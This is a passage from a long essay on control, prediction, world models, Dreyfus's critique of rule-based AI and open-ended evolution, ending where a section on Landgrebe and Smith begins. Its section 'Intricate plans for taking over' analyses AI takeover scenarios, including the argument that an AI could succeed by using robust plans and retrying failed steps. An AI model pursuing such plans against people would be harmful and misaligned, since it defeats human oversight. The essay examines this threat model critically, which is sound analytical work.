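### Trading speed, foresight and strength

Gwern describes the speed of control, the quality of prediction and the strength of intervention as substitutes for one another. A fast controller can manage with poor forecasts and weak interventions, while a slow one needs better forecasts, stronger interventions or both. Masatoshi Ishikawa's laboratory in Tokyo built an extreme example, a robot hand that wins every round of rock-paper-scissors against people. A high-speed camera detects the shape that a person's hand is starting to form, and the robot makes the winning shape within milliseconds, without having to predict the person's choice.

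The economists Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, studied the same trade for people who plan for the long term. In their model, a decision-maker chooses a number *X* in every period, such as a level of production or a tax rate. The best value for that period, *θ*, changes unpredictably. Each period costs

½(*X* − *θ*)² + ½*α*(change in *X*)².

The first part is the cost of being badly adapted to present conditions, and the second is the cost of adjusting, which depends on *α*. Each period, the decision-maker receives new forecasts for all future periods, and the model lets their accuracy vary separately for each number of periods ahead.

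Because the adjustment cost is squared, one change of 10 units costs ten times as much as ten changes of 1 unit. A long-range forecast is useful because it allows a gradual change, but changing early means being badly adapted in the meantime. Suppose *θ* will jump from 0 to 10 in the tenth period, and *α* is 1. Changing everything at the last moment has a total cost of 50, while moving up by one unit in each of the ten periods has a total cost of 147.5. The best plan is to start only slightly early. If future costs count as much as present ones, the weight of a forecast in the best plan is multiplied by about 0.38 for each further period, so conditions five periods away count for less than a hundredth as much as present ones.

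Higher adjustment costs make long-run forecasts more valuable, but Millner and Heyen found that short-run forecasts can matter much more than long-run ones even when those costs are large. They used a stylised model in which one period's conditions don't help predict the next, so they demonstrated a possibility and did not measure any real economy. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) contrasts planners who can keep adjusting with farmers, who have to choose a crop at the start of the season and cannot change it two months later.

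### Where feedback fails

Feedback helps little when an action or its result is irreversible, as with a rocket launch or the extinction of a species. A farmer who has planted the wrong crop cannot correct the choice that year, even with better information. In such cases, an agent needs either an accurate forecast or a plan that works in most possible futures.

Slow measurement causes a similar problem. If cases in an epidemic double every three days and reports arrive two weeks late, the actual epidemic is about 25 times as large as the reported one. Officials can allow for the expected growth, but they cannot yet see whether their latest measures have changed the growth rate.

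Weak actuators can fail even when the measurements are perfect. If the motor in the cart example can move the cart only one millimetre every tenth of a second, it can correct errors of up to about 14 millimetres. Larger errors grow faster than the motor can reduce them.

Opponents can also be unpredictable, and some can adapt. If both players in rock-paper-scissors reveal their hands at the same time and one chooses at random, the other will win a third of the rounds on average, however intelligent they are. An opponent with its own feedback loop can notice an intervention and undo it.

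### Whether a good controller needs a model

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed to prove that successful control requires a model. A thermostat seems to be a counterexample, since it keeps a room warm without any obvious model of the weather. They accepted that simple feedback works, but thought it inferior because it responds only after an error has occurred. For instance, a cow's brain triggers more heat production when its blood cools, but normally nerves in the skin detect cold air first, and the body reacts before the blood temperature falls.

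Their theorem concerns a system that can be in various states *s*, a regulator that responds to each with an action *r*, and an outcome *z* that depends on both. The best regulator is the one that makes the outcomes as constant as possible, which they measured by the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*).

Entropy is zero when only one outcome occurs. If a regulator sometimes responds to the same state with two actions that lead to different outcomes, it can lower the entropy by always choosing the action with the more common outcome. The best regulator therefore uses different actions in the same state only if they lead to the same outcome, and the simplest of the best regulators uses just one action for each state. Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model because its actions are a function of the system's states.

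This is a very weak sense of "model". A lid that always stays shut keeps rain out of a barrel in any weather. Its position is a constant function of the weather, so the lid counts as a model of the weather. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, adds that the proof assumes the regulator already knows the state of the system perfectly.

Wentworth described conditions under which a regulator does need a real model. The regulator receives information before it learns which task it must do, and it has to store as little as possible while still being able to make the best decision in every task. A traveller who can look at a map for one minute before learning the destination is in this position. If the possible tasks are varied enough, the stored information must be equivalent to the probabilities of all the system's possible states, given what the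 regulator has observed.

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as it receives information. But these beliefs depend partly on the observer's interpretation, and they may be trivial, as they would be for the lid.

### What general agents have to know

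*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result for agents that can achieve many different goals. The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states, which the agent can observe completely. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action in one state leads to another state never changes. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* steps, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

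An observer can then work out the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose pressing a button lights a lamp with an unknown probability. The observer asks the agent to bet on whether the lamp will light more than *k* times in 100 presses, then to press the button 100 times, and repeats this with different values of *k*. A competent agent will choose the likelier bet unless the two are almost equally likely. If it switches from "more than *k*" to "at most *k*" when *k* is about 30, the lamp lights about 30 per cent of the time.

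For an event with true probability *P*, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

With *P* = 0.3, *n* = 101 and *δ* = 0.1, the formula allows an error of about 0.07. The estimate becomes more accurate as the agent handles longer goals, but in practice it can still be poor for rare events. If an event has a probability of one in a thousand, the same *n* and *δ* allow an error almost five times the probability itself, so an agent can be competent by this standard and know almost nothing about rare disasters.

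In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. They also proved that agents that pursue only immediate results do not need a world model. Such an agent's choices can reveal which action is more likely to work, but not the probability that it will.

Later work has extended the theorem and clarified its limits. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proved versions for agents that choose partly at random and for environments they can only partly observe. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) shows that competence with a limited set of actions implies a model of only those actions. According to *World Models in Pieces* (2026), if an agent lacks competence at some of the relevant goals, its behaviour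 may fit a false model just as well as the true one. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) assumes only good average performance, but adds that the recovered model generally doesn't determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently.

Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent's general ability is limited by how well it can learn the way the world works. Where it can't learn a good enough model beforehand, it will have to learn by acting, only as fast as the environment responds. This counts against the idea that intelligence could make up for missing knowledge of the world.

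However, the world model in the theorem consists of probabilities, so an agent does not have to predict exactly what a chaotic system will do. An agent that knows a fair coin lands heads half the time has a perfect model of the coin in this sense. The theorem also covers agents that can achieve almost any goal in their environment. An agent with one purpose, like the player who presses the button that pays, may need to know much less.

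### Intricate plans for taking over

AI Impacts applies chaos theory to a kind of story sometimes told about dangerous AI. In such a story, an AI confined to a computer says something that makes its user speak in a slightly different tone to the next person, starting a chain of events that ends with factories building deadly nanotechnology. AI Impacts calls this ridiculous because the chain would at some point depend on something chaotic that no intelligence could predict. It also says that many people's concerns about AI do not depend on such stories.

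A plan with 20 steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of going as intended, works about 12 per cent of the time. But if the planner notices each failure and can repeat the step once, each step works 99 per cent of the time and the whole plan about 82 per cent.

Commenters on LessWrong replied that a capable agent would avoid plans that depend on unpredictable details. For example, it could approach a thousand people and work with whoever responded well, instead of relying on one person's exact reaction. They added that an AI would not have to predict the world perfectly to defeat humans, who face the same chaos. If the need to predict chaotic systems made planning impossible, people could not run companies or win wars either.

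This reply refutes the claim that chaos makes an AI takeover impossible, but it doesn't show that a takeover is likely. An AI acting against people would have opponents who adapt, and a single failure that they noticed might end the attempt. The 82 per cent figure was calculated as if every failed step could be repeated. How much an AI could achieve also depends on how many useful regularities people have not yet discovered, which cannot be determined from chaos theory.

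In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made a more moderate argument. According to AI Impacts, they claim that intelligence helps most with short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, and less with long-term goals, where even the best performers rely on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people assisted by specialised AI systems could compete with a superintelligence.

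AI Impacts objects that finding and using good rules of thumb is difficult. It thinks extra intelligence brings less benefit in a chaotic system, but the best performance still takes as much skill. The Swedish data might also reflect a trade-off, if chief executives need charm as well as intelligence. And people do badly at many tasks that are not inherently unpredictable.

Feedback weakens Barak and Edelman's distinction further, because an agent can pursue a long-term goal through many short-term decisions. If two companies started at the same size and one grew 1 per cent a week faster than the other, it would be about 68 per cent larger after a year, even if neither could foresee the following month. A human chief executive with good AI advisers might make the same decisions and gain the same advantage. The executive would fall behind mainly where conditions changed faster than they could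 read and approve the advice.

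## Skill, relevance and the body: what resists being written as rules

The theorem that general agents contain world models applies to an environment with a finite set of states, all of which the agent can observe. From the 1960s until his death in 2017, the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that everyday life has no such ready-made set. He thought programs that needed one would fail at things people find easy, such as following a conversation.

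### Four assumptions of early AI

Most AI researchers of the 1960s wrote programs that manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. In a 1972 book on what computers can't do, Dreyfus traced their optimism to four assumptions:

- The biological assumption is that the brain processes information in separate on-or-off steps, as a digital computer does.
- The psychological assumption is that the mind works by applying formal rules to pieces of information.
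- The epistemological assumption is that rules can describe all orderly human behaviour, and that a computer can use those rules to reproduce it.
- The ontological assumption is that the world consists of facts that are independent of one another and that someone could list.

AI could succeed even if the biological and psychological assumptions were false. Dreyfus noted that equations describe a planet's path around the Sun, though the planet doesn't solve them. Rules might describe a human skill in the same way, even if nobody follows them. The epistemological and ontological assumptions therefore matter most for machines.

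Dreyfus argued against the epistemological assumption by pointing out that people understand sentences that break the rules. Someone discussing a promising author might say "the idea is in the pen", and listeners understand even though an idea is not a physical object. He also used an argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A rule applies only in certain situations, so a program needs another rule to recognise those situations, a further rule to apply that one, and so on for ever. Programmers can stop this regress by letting the machine respond directly to fixed data, such as the brightness of each point in a camera image. Dreyfus replied that a point of light means nothing by itself, and that the program would again have to know the situation to interpret it.

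Dreyfus challenged the ontological assumption by arguing that everyday facts depend on their human setting. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, had treated a situation as a complete physical state of the world and used "being at home" as an example. Dreyfus answered that people can be at home while in the garden, and can stand inside a house they own without being at home because they haven't moved in.

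Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought that a list of facts could give a machine common sense. He estimated in 1968 that a machine would need about a hundred thousand pieces of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations and a million for very great intelligence, and he invited doubters to multiply by ten. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began to write such a list, called Cyc. By 2017 it held about 25 million facts and rules, more than ten times Minsky's higher estimate. Companies found uses for Cyc, but it never achieved general common sense. A better-organised list might have done more, but Cyc is strong evidence that writing down facts is not enough.

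### What a cyclist knows

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, used cycling to show that people can have a skill without being able to state it. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the turn pushes the bicycle upright again. If the bicycle leans at an angle *θ* and moves at speed *v*, the turn that balances the lean has a radius of

*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan *θ*),

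where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of five degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. At half that speed it is about 7 metres, so a slow cyclist has to steer much more sharply.

Cyclists make these corrections constantly, and hardly any of them know the formula. Knowing it wouldn't help a beginner, because the bicycle would fall over before anyone could finish the calculation. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". His example shows that cyclists learn something other than the mathematical description of cycling, even though a physicist can give a very good one.

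### A robot that must ignore almost everything

In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem. A robot that reasons from explicit facts has to decide which of them an action leaves unchanged. Moving a cup changes the cup's position but not its colour or the price of tea. If a robot knows 1,000 facts and can perform 100 actions, its programmers may have to write nearly 100,000 statements, one for each fact that each action leaves unchanged.

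By the 1990s logicians had largely solved this version with a default rule, under which every fact stays the same unless the listed effects of an action change it. But someone still has to list the effects, and these depend on the circumstances. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the difficulty in 1984 with a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers then build a robot that works out every consequence of its actions, but the bomb explodes while it is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. Their next robot separates relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, and its bomb explodes while it is listing thousands of things to ignore.

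Philosophers now often call this wider difficulty the "frame problem". Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines it as the difficulty of explaining how a non-magical system can think and act according to what is relevant in its context.

Minsky proposed to organise knowledge into "frames", each listing the facts that normally matter in a typical situation, such as a birthday party. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, objects that a program would first have to recognise that it was at a birthday party, which would require another frame, and so on. Physics World's *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* likewise concludes that there is no "frame of all frames". Researchers avoided the difficulty by building "micro-worlds", where they decided beforehand which few features could be relevant. Micro-worlds are examples of what decision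 theorists call small worlds, where the possible states and actions can be listed in advance.

In the 1980s Rodney Brooks of MIT built robots that kept checking their sensors instead of consulting a stored description of the world, so they had no description to update. Dreyfus called this an important advance, but objected that the robots responded only to a few fixed features, as ants do, and so avoided the problem of relevance without solving it. He said the same of Pengi, a program by Phil Agre and David Chapman that played a video game in which the player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. When a block was close, a fixed rule determined the response, and the program learned nothing from the result.

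Dreyfus took his account of relevance from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. On this account, people learn through practice to perceive finer differences between situations, and each situation then draws a more suitable response from them. They do not store what they learn as facts in the mind. Someone who has lived in a city for years doesn't have to look up facts about its streets, because the streets look different to them than they do to a newcomer.

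Reynolds (2024) argues in *Framing the Predictive Mind* that the frame problem also affects predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors. Replacing rules with predictions may therefore not be enough to solve it. Language models learn by predicting text, and only tests can show how well they pick out what is relevant.

### How the world comes to have objects

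The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith took the attack on the ontological assumption further. In *On the Origin of Objects* (1996), he argued that the world does not come already divided into objects. People and animals have to divide it up in ways that suit what they are doing, which he called registration. For example, a sailor counting the islands in a rocky bay may include every rock that could damage a boat, while a botanist counts only those with soil. There is no correct number of islands until someone decides what counts as one.

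Early AI programs worked with objects that their programmers had already picked out. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Cantwell Smith credited neural networks with real progress because they start from masses of fine detail, such as the pixels of a photograph. He still thought they were capable only of calculation, however powerful, which he called "reckoning". "Judgment", in his sense, requires a commitment to the world itself. A person with judgment distinguishes the world from their representation of it, and cares enough about the difference to correct the representation when it is wrong.

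This definition of judgment combines an ability with a motive. Researchers can test whether a system detects and corrects its mistakes. Programming assistants already do so to some extent when they run their code, read the error messages and revise the code. Testing whether a system cares about being right is much harder. A lack of care would limit what a machine could predict or control only if it also made the machine's behaviour worse.

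### Whether understanding needs a body

The philosopher Evan Thompson gives a careful version of the argument from embodiment in *Mind in Life* (2007). A bacterium swims towards sugar. The sugar has the same chemical structure whether or not the bacterium is there, but it is food only for something that must eat to stay alive. Thompson argues that meaning of this basic kind exists only for living things, because they have to keep themselves alive. By this argument, nothing has that kind of meaning for a language model, even if it can write accurately about hunger.

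In the late 1980s, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart pointed out in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* that examples never determine a single correct generalisation. The sequence 2, 4, 8 could continue with 16, if each number doubles, or with 14, if the gaps grow by two each time. Most people share a sense of which answer is reasonable. The brothers argued that a neural network learning from its own experience might share that sense only if it had human needs, desires and emotions, and a humanlike body that could move and be injured.

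Thompson's argument is about what gives things meaning, so a machine could behave competently even if he is right. Experiments can count against the brothers' claim, because it is about competence. Lenat cited the neurologist Oliver Sacks's account of Madeleine, a blind woman who could not use her hands and had learned about the world mainly from books read to her. Dreyfus replied that she still had feelings and a body that could move through the world. Her case shows how much people can learn through language, but not what a system without a body could learn.

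### Three claims about rules

Arguments about skill often run together three different claims:

- People cannot state the skill as explicit rules.
- A computer cannot learn the skill.
- No computation can reproduce the skill.

Polanyi's cyclist supports only the claim that people cannot put their skill into words. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm published a program that learned to balance and steer a simulated bicycle without being given a rule for balancing. It tried different movements, received a penalty when the bicycle fell, and gradually settled on the movements that worked.

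In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), the mathematician and AI researcher Seymour Papert had accused Dreyfus of a similar confusion. He complained that Dreyfus treated his inability to imagine how an algorithm would work as a reason to believe that none could exist. This objection is sound, though Papert's tone was hostile.

A neural network that recognises handwritten digits shows why. Suppose it receives the brightness of 784 points in an image, combines them in 100 artificial neurons, and uses the results to calculate a score for each digit from 0 to 9. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the total. The network has 79,510 adjustable numbers, all initially random. During training, a program feeds the network thousands of labelled digits and repeatedly changes each number slightly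 to reduce the errors. The trained network identifies about 98 per cent of new digits correctly.

Nobody gave the network a rule for what a 7 looks like, and nobody could write one that worked as well. But the network is plainly computable. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person with a pencil could do the roughly 79,000 multiplications for one image in about nine days, without knowing that the numbers had anything to do with handwriting. Large language models do the same kind of arithmetic with billions of weights or more.

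If one calls the weights rules, the epistemological assumption survives in a weak form. Dreyfus and Dreyfus anticipated this argument. They accepted that every neuron in a simple network detects some "highly abstract feature", but added that most of these features have no name and no obvious meaning to people. If the network learned one more example, some of the features would change. The weights reproduce the skill but don't provide the theory of it that researchers in the 1960s had hoped to find.

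A task can also be computable but impossible to learn from examples in practice. Modern encryption depends on this. A computer with the key can decode a message quickly, but a computer without it could be trained on millions of coded messages and learn nothing useful, unless the encryption has a flaw. A computer's failure to learn a task is therefore not evidence that the task is uncomputable.

Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics of the nervous system, given enough memory and time, but he doubted that the universe could supply enough. He cited Hans Bremermann's calculation that a gram of matter can process at most 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second. This limit gives his doubt little support, because in 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that a brain model that follows the random motion of molecules would need 10⁴³ operations per second, far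 below the limit for a single gram.

### Common sense since 2025

In 1960 the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel wrote that no existing or imaginable program could work out what "pen" means in "the box was in the pen", a sentence from a story about a child finding his toy box. Today's language models easily identify the pen as a playpen, and they also correctly interpret Dreyfus's sentence about the idea in the pen.

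They do so with a mechanism called attention, which calculates how strongly each word in a text should affect how the others are interpreted. Because the story mentions a child and a toy box, they interpret "pen" as an enclosure. Training sets the numbers that control this process, so programmers don't have to list which facts are relevant to which sentences. Dreyfus had argued that a computer must define parts independently and then build wholes from them, whereas people hear a beat as syncopated only within a rhythm. A language model, however, interprets each word using the words around it. This also avoids his regress, since the model doesn't have to identify the situation before it starts interpreting the words.

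Language models can still miss what is relevant. In February 2026 the software company Opper asked 53 models whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The car has to be there, but 42 models recommended walking. When Opper repeated the question ten times, five models answered correctly every time. About 72 per cent of 10,000 human respondents chose driving. One trick question is a narrow test, but it shows how differently models of the same period could perform.

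Irrelevant information can also mislead reasoning models. In 2025 Meghana Rajeev and colleagues added to mathematics problems a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. The models they tested became more than twice as likely to give a wrong answer, although they still solved most of the problems.

### Unfamiliar puzzles

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-2, a test of coloured-grid puzzles, in March 2025. The solver has to work out from a few examples how one grid turns into another, then apply the pattern to a new grid. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, and people who took the test averaged about 60 per cent. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 3 per cent soon after the release. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85 per cent, at roughly $14 per puzzle.

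More than one rule always fits the examples in these puzzles, so solving them depends on the shared sense of a reasonable answer that the Dreyfus brothers described. Gemini has no human body, so its score is good evidence against their suggestion that a network would need one to generalise as people do. It may have acquired this sense of what is reasonable from text that people wrote and from similar puzzles. The test leaves out much of the problem of relevance, though, because everything the solver needs is already on the grid.

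### Robots in kitchens

Robots have improved too, but their results are harder to compare. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.5 system could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes not in its training data. It still had trouble with some unfamiliar drawer handles and cupboards that were hard to open. In November 2025 the company reported that a later system had made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. It had learned partly from its own practice and from human corrections.

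In January 2026 another company, Figure, showed a humanoid robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in a continuous four-minute run. A video of one success doesn't show how often the robot fails. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a 2025 contest, gave a broader measure by setting 50 long household tasks in a simulated home. The winning entry scored 26 per cent, including credit for partly completed tasks.

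Such results fit the view that everyday physical skill is harder for machines than chess, but they don't show that machines can't acquire it. Robots now adapt to rooms and objects that their designers never described, which Brooks's early robots and Pengi could not do.

### Which of Dreyfus's predictions failed

Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities by how far computers could master them. He thought simple formal tasks such as noughts and crosses were fully programmable. Chess was programmable in principle, but he expected progress to stall because the number of possible moves grows so quickly. He thought digital computers could not translate natural language, solve riddles or recognise distorted patterns, and he could name no kind of program that would work for these tasks.

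His expectation about chess proved wrong in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. He was also wrong about translation and pattern recognition. He wrote that a machine would need a body to be at home in the world, and so to use natural language, but language models use it without one.

Dreyfus could fairly reply that his main target was intelligence built from explicit rules and listed facts. That approach stalled, and programs that learned from examples succeeded where it had failed. He had written in 1972 that a computer could simulate a network of randomly connected neurons, and that such a program would not be the rule-based kind he was criticising. By the late 1980s, Dreyfus and Dreyfus were arguing that neural networks deserved a chance, though they suspected that these networks might also fail to achieve common sense.

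A weaker defence is that machines only imitate understanding. Schuering and Schmid, in *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024), accept that AI systems have come closer to disproving Dreyfus, but conclude that they make moral and other judgments only by following rules that experts supply. This description suits the older expert systems they discuss better than a network that learned from examples. They also attribute Dreyfus's continuing relevance partly to the many ways people can interpret his claims, which makes the claims difficult to refute but no more likely to be true.

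Dreyfus was right that a machine can't get everyday skill from a list of facts, which matters for the idea that intelligence alone could master the world. A machine has to learn skills from examples or practice, and some skills have far fewer examples than others. Language models can learn from trillions of written words, but there is no comparable record of how much force it takes to open a stiff drawer.

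## Living and open-ended systems whose possibilities cannot be listed in advance

Machines that learn from examples do best when new situations resemble old ones. Some theoretical biologists argue that life keeps producing entirely new kinds of situations that nobody, however intelligent, could have included in a model beforehand.

### What a model fixes at the start

A standard scientific model has a list of variables, a space containing every combination of values they can take, and a rule for how the values change. For example, an ecologist might model a pond with two variables, the amount of algae *x* and the number of fish *y*. The possible states are all pairs of non-negative numbers, and the rule might be

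d*x*/d*t* = *ax* − *bxy*

d*y*/d*t* = *cxy* − *ky*.

The algae grow and the fish eat them. The fish multiply when they have food and die off when they do not. Given today's populations and the constants *a*, *b*, *c* and *k*, a computer can calculate the populations at any later date.

Physicists call the set of a system's possible states its phase space. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) argue in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* that physicists can calculate what a system will do because they can describe its phase space in advance. They argue that in evolution the phase space itself keeps changing, in ways nobody can describe beforehand.

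### From lung to swim bladder

Their main example is the swim bladder, a sac of gas that keeps a fish from sinking. A one-kilogram fish with a density of 1.07 grams per cubic centimetre takes up about 935 cubic centimetres, so it sinks in fresh water. With 65 cubic centimetres of gas in a sac, it takes up a full litre and can hover.

The swim bladder evolved from the lungs of early fish. Longo and colleagues suggest that water got into some lungs, and that the resulting sac of air and water could evolve into an organ for controlling buoyancy. This is a preadaptation, in which a side effect of an existing part becomes useful in new circumstances. Similarly, jaw bones of early vertebrates became the small bones of the middle ear.

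The swim bladder also created a new place to live. A worm might evolve that lives only in swim bladders, and nobody could have described its habitat before swim bladders existed. To include the worm, the ecologist would have to add a third variable and new terms to the pond model, because running the two original equations for longer would never produce it.

Longo and colleagues argue that nobody could name all the preadaptations that might arise in humans over the next three million years, because nobody can list every future environment or every feature that might prove useful in one, or know when such a list is complete. They conclude that no law of motion determines the course of evolution.

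Longo and colleagues claim that evolution adds variables of new kinds, which is a different problem from having too many possibilities. There are about 10²⁶⁰ possible proteins made of 200 amino acids, far more than the universe could ever have produced, but a short program could list them all if it had enough time. Physicists can also handle a changing number of variables, such as in a gas where the number of particles varies, because every new electron has the same properties as the others.

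They limit the claim in two ways. They accept that physics may fully explain how an existing heart works, so their argument concerns the history of life, not how a living body works. They also note that octopuses and vertebrates evolved similar eyes independently. Someone who understood optics might have predicted that such eyes would evolve, even if they could not have predicted which animals would have them.

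### Small worlds and large worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage made a similar distinction for decisions in 1954. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The egg is either good or rotten, so the three actions have six possible outcomes, from a six-egg omelette to five ruined eggs. The cook can estimate how likely the egg is to be rotten, decide how good each outcome would be, and choose the action that is best on average.

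Savage called a simplified situation like this a small world. He thought it would be ridiculous to plan even a picnic by considering everything that might happen. Later writers call a situation a large world if nobody can list all its possible states and actions beforehand.

In a 2022 paper, Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman used this idea to argue that algorithms can't achieve true artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning the broad abilities of a person. They pointed out that an engine block can power a car, but people can also use it as a paperweight or crack coconuts on it. They argued that nobody can list all the uses of an object, and that an algorithm can deal only with possibilities its programmer has at least implicitly defined. They concluded that only organisms can discover new uses.

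Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, extend the argument to every living thing, including bacteria. It has four steps:

1. Organisms live in a large world, where any of countless features might matter.
2. Before an organism can solve a problem, it has to pick out the relevant features, which turns the large world into a small one.
3. An algorithm cannot do this, because it works within a fixed set of symbols and rules. Choosing the relevant features would be a further problem with its own set of possibilities, and so on for ever.
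4. Organisms do it all the time, so this ability is not an algorithm.

The third step restates the frame problem and is the weakest. A system doesn't have to solve a separate problem of relevance if it is built to respond to some things and not others. Jaeger and colleagues' own example of a bacterium shows this. Some bacteria find sugar by changing direction less often when its concentration is rising. Jaeger and colleagues count this as picking out what is relevant, and attribute it to natural selection over countless generations. A few lines of code can steer a simulated bacterium in the same way. The programmer decided that sugar was relevant, but the real bacterium didn't decide this for itself either. Its response evolved through natural selection, which programs can also imitate.

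Jaeger and colleagues also reply that a program has no goals of its own because it doesn't have to keep itself alive. This may be an important difference between organisms and machines, but it concerns why a system acts rather than what it can achieve, since a machine that pursues someone else's goal can still find the sugar.

They also rely on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who noted that the parts of a living cell make one another. Enzymes, for example, help build the cell's other enzymes. Rosen claimed to prove that no algorithm could fully capture a system with this circular organisation. If he was right, the physical Church-Turing thesis is false. But Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho concluded in 2006 that the proof was wrong. In 2009 Longo, Matteo Mossio and John Stewart published a way to express Rosen's circular organisation in computable form. Longo and colleagues also state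 that such circular definitions pose no logical problem.

Jaeger and colleagues accept that a computer can imitate organisms and approximate what they do, but deny that it could ever capture them completely. They also say their account needs no new forces or laws of physics. They argue that if Rosen was right, the organisation of living things is itself a physical process that computation cannot fully capture, but this argument depends on his disputed proof. They may well be right that organisms, like storms, are not computers, but it doesn't follow that a computer can't simulate an organism.

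### New functions that nobody programmed

A simulation could produce a swim bladder without having a variable called "swim bladder". If a program calculated the forces on all the matter in a pond, a simulated fish with the right amount of gas inside it would hover. A biologist could then notice the new organ and name it, as biologists did with real fish. The variables that Longo and colleagues say nobody can list belong to the biologist's description, while the molecules could go on obeying the same physical laws in the same physical phase space.

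This reply shows that being unable to list evolution's possibilities in advance doesn't make evolution uncomputable. But it helps little with predicting evolution, because a cubic metre of water contains about 3 × 10²⁸ molecules, and random mutations would send each run of the simulation down a different path.

Much simpler programs have also produced functions that nobody put into them. In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs copied themselves with occasional errors. He started with one program of 80 instructions, and programs of only 45 soon appeared. These had lost the instructions for copying themselves and used those of their neighbours instead. Ray had not programmed these parasites, and they could survive only because longer programs already existed, just as the worm could survive only in a fish with a swim bladder.

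Tierra is a counterexample to the claim that a computation can produce only functions that its programmer listed, but it does not show that a computation could be as inventive as life on Earth. Tierra eventually stopped producing major innovations, and nobody has yet built an artificial world that keeps producing new forms as life has. Researchers don't know whether such worlds have been too small and simple, or whether they lack something essential.

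A program could in principle list future functions by printing every possible text of 1,000 letters and spaces, of which there are about 10¹⁴³¹. If someone could describe a future organ in a text of that length, the description would be on the list. Longo and colleagues object that new functions may need new words with new meanings, but writers can often explain a new word with old ones. For example, a swim bladder is "a sac of gas that keeps a fish from sinking". However, almost everything on the list would be false or meaningless. To pick out the functions that could really evolve, someone would have to understand or test an enormous number of possible organisms and environments.

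### Learners that can add variables

A forecaster can sometimes estimate the chance of a surprise without knowing what it will be. In 1953 I. J. Good published a method for this, based on an idea of Turing's. Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 insects, and 30 of them belong to species caught only once. The chance that the next insect belongs to a new species is then about 30 in 1,000, or 3 per cent.

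Longo and colleagues claim that assigning probabilities requires first knowing the full space of possibilities. Good's method is a partial counterexample, because it doesn't require a list of the missing species. But it assumes that the next insect comes from the same population as the others, and it can't be used to predict what a new species would be like or to foresee a new trait such as the swim bladder.

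Some learning systems can also add categories when new data do not fit the old ones. A camera always sends a robot the same number of pixels, but those pixels can show objects that did not exist when engineers built the camera. Jaeger and colleagues object that programmers still supply, even if indirectly, the framework within which a machine learns. That is true, but people also have a fixed set of senses, and they can recognise new inventions with a retina that has about 100 million light-sensitive cells.

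*Shared worlds, shared minds* (2025), an article on embodied AI, contrasts living things, which learn how the world works by acting in it while trying to survive, with current generative AI systems, which learn passively from data. This difference matters for finding new uses for objects, which people often discover by trying them out. The limit is a practical one that comes from how engineers have trained these systems, not from computation itself, since robots can also learn by practising.

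A superintelligence would still face a large world. It could probably imagine far more possibilities than people can, and notice new ones sooner, but it would have no way to know that its list was complete. It therefore could not rely on a plan that was safe only if nothing unforeseen happened. Savage contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". In a large world, even a very intelligent planner would often have to follow the second.

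### Landgrebe and Smith's proof of impossibility

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, reach a stronger conclusion from mathematics. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher. A reviewer for Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, a series on a popular blog, had looked for the best book-length technical argument against an imminent AI catastrophe and settled on theirs. They argue as follows:

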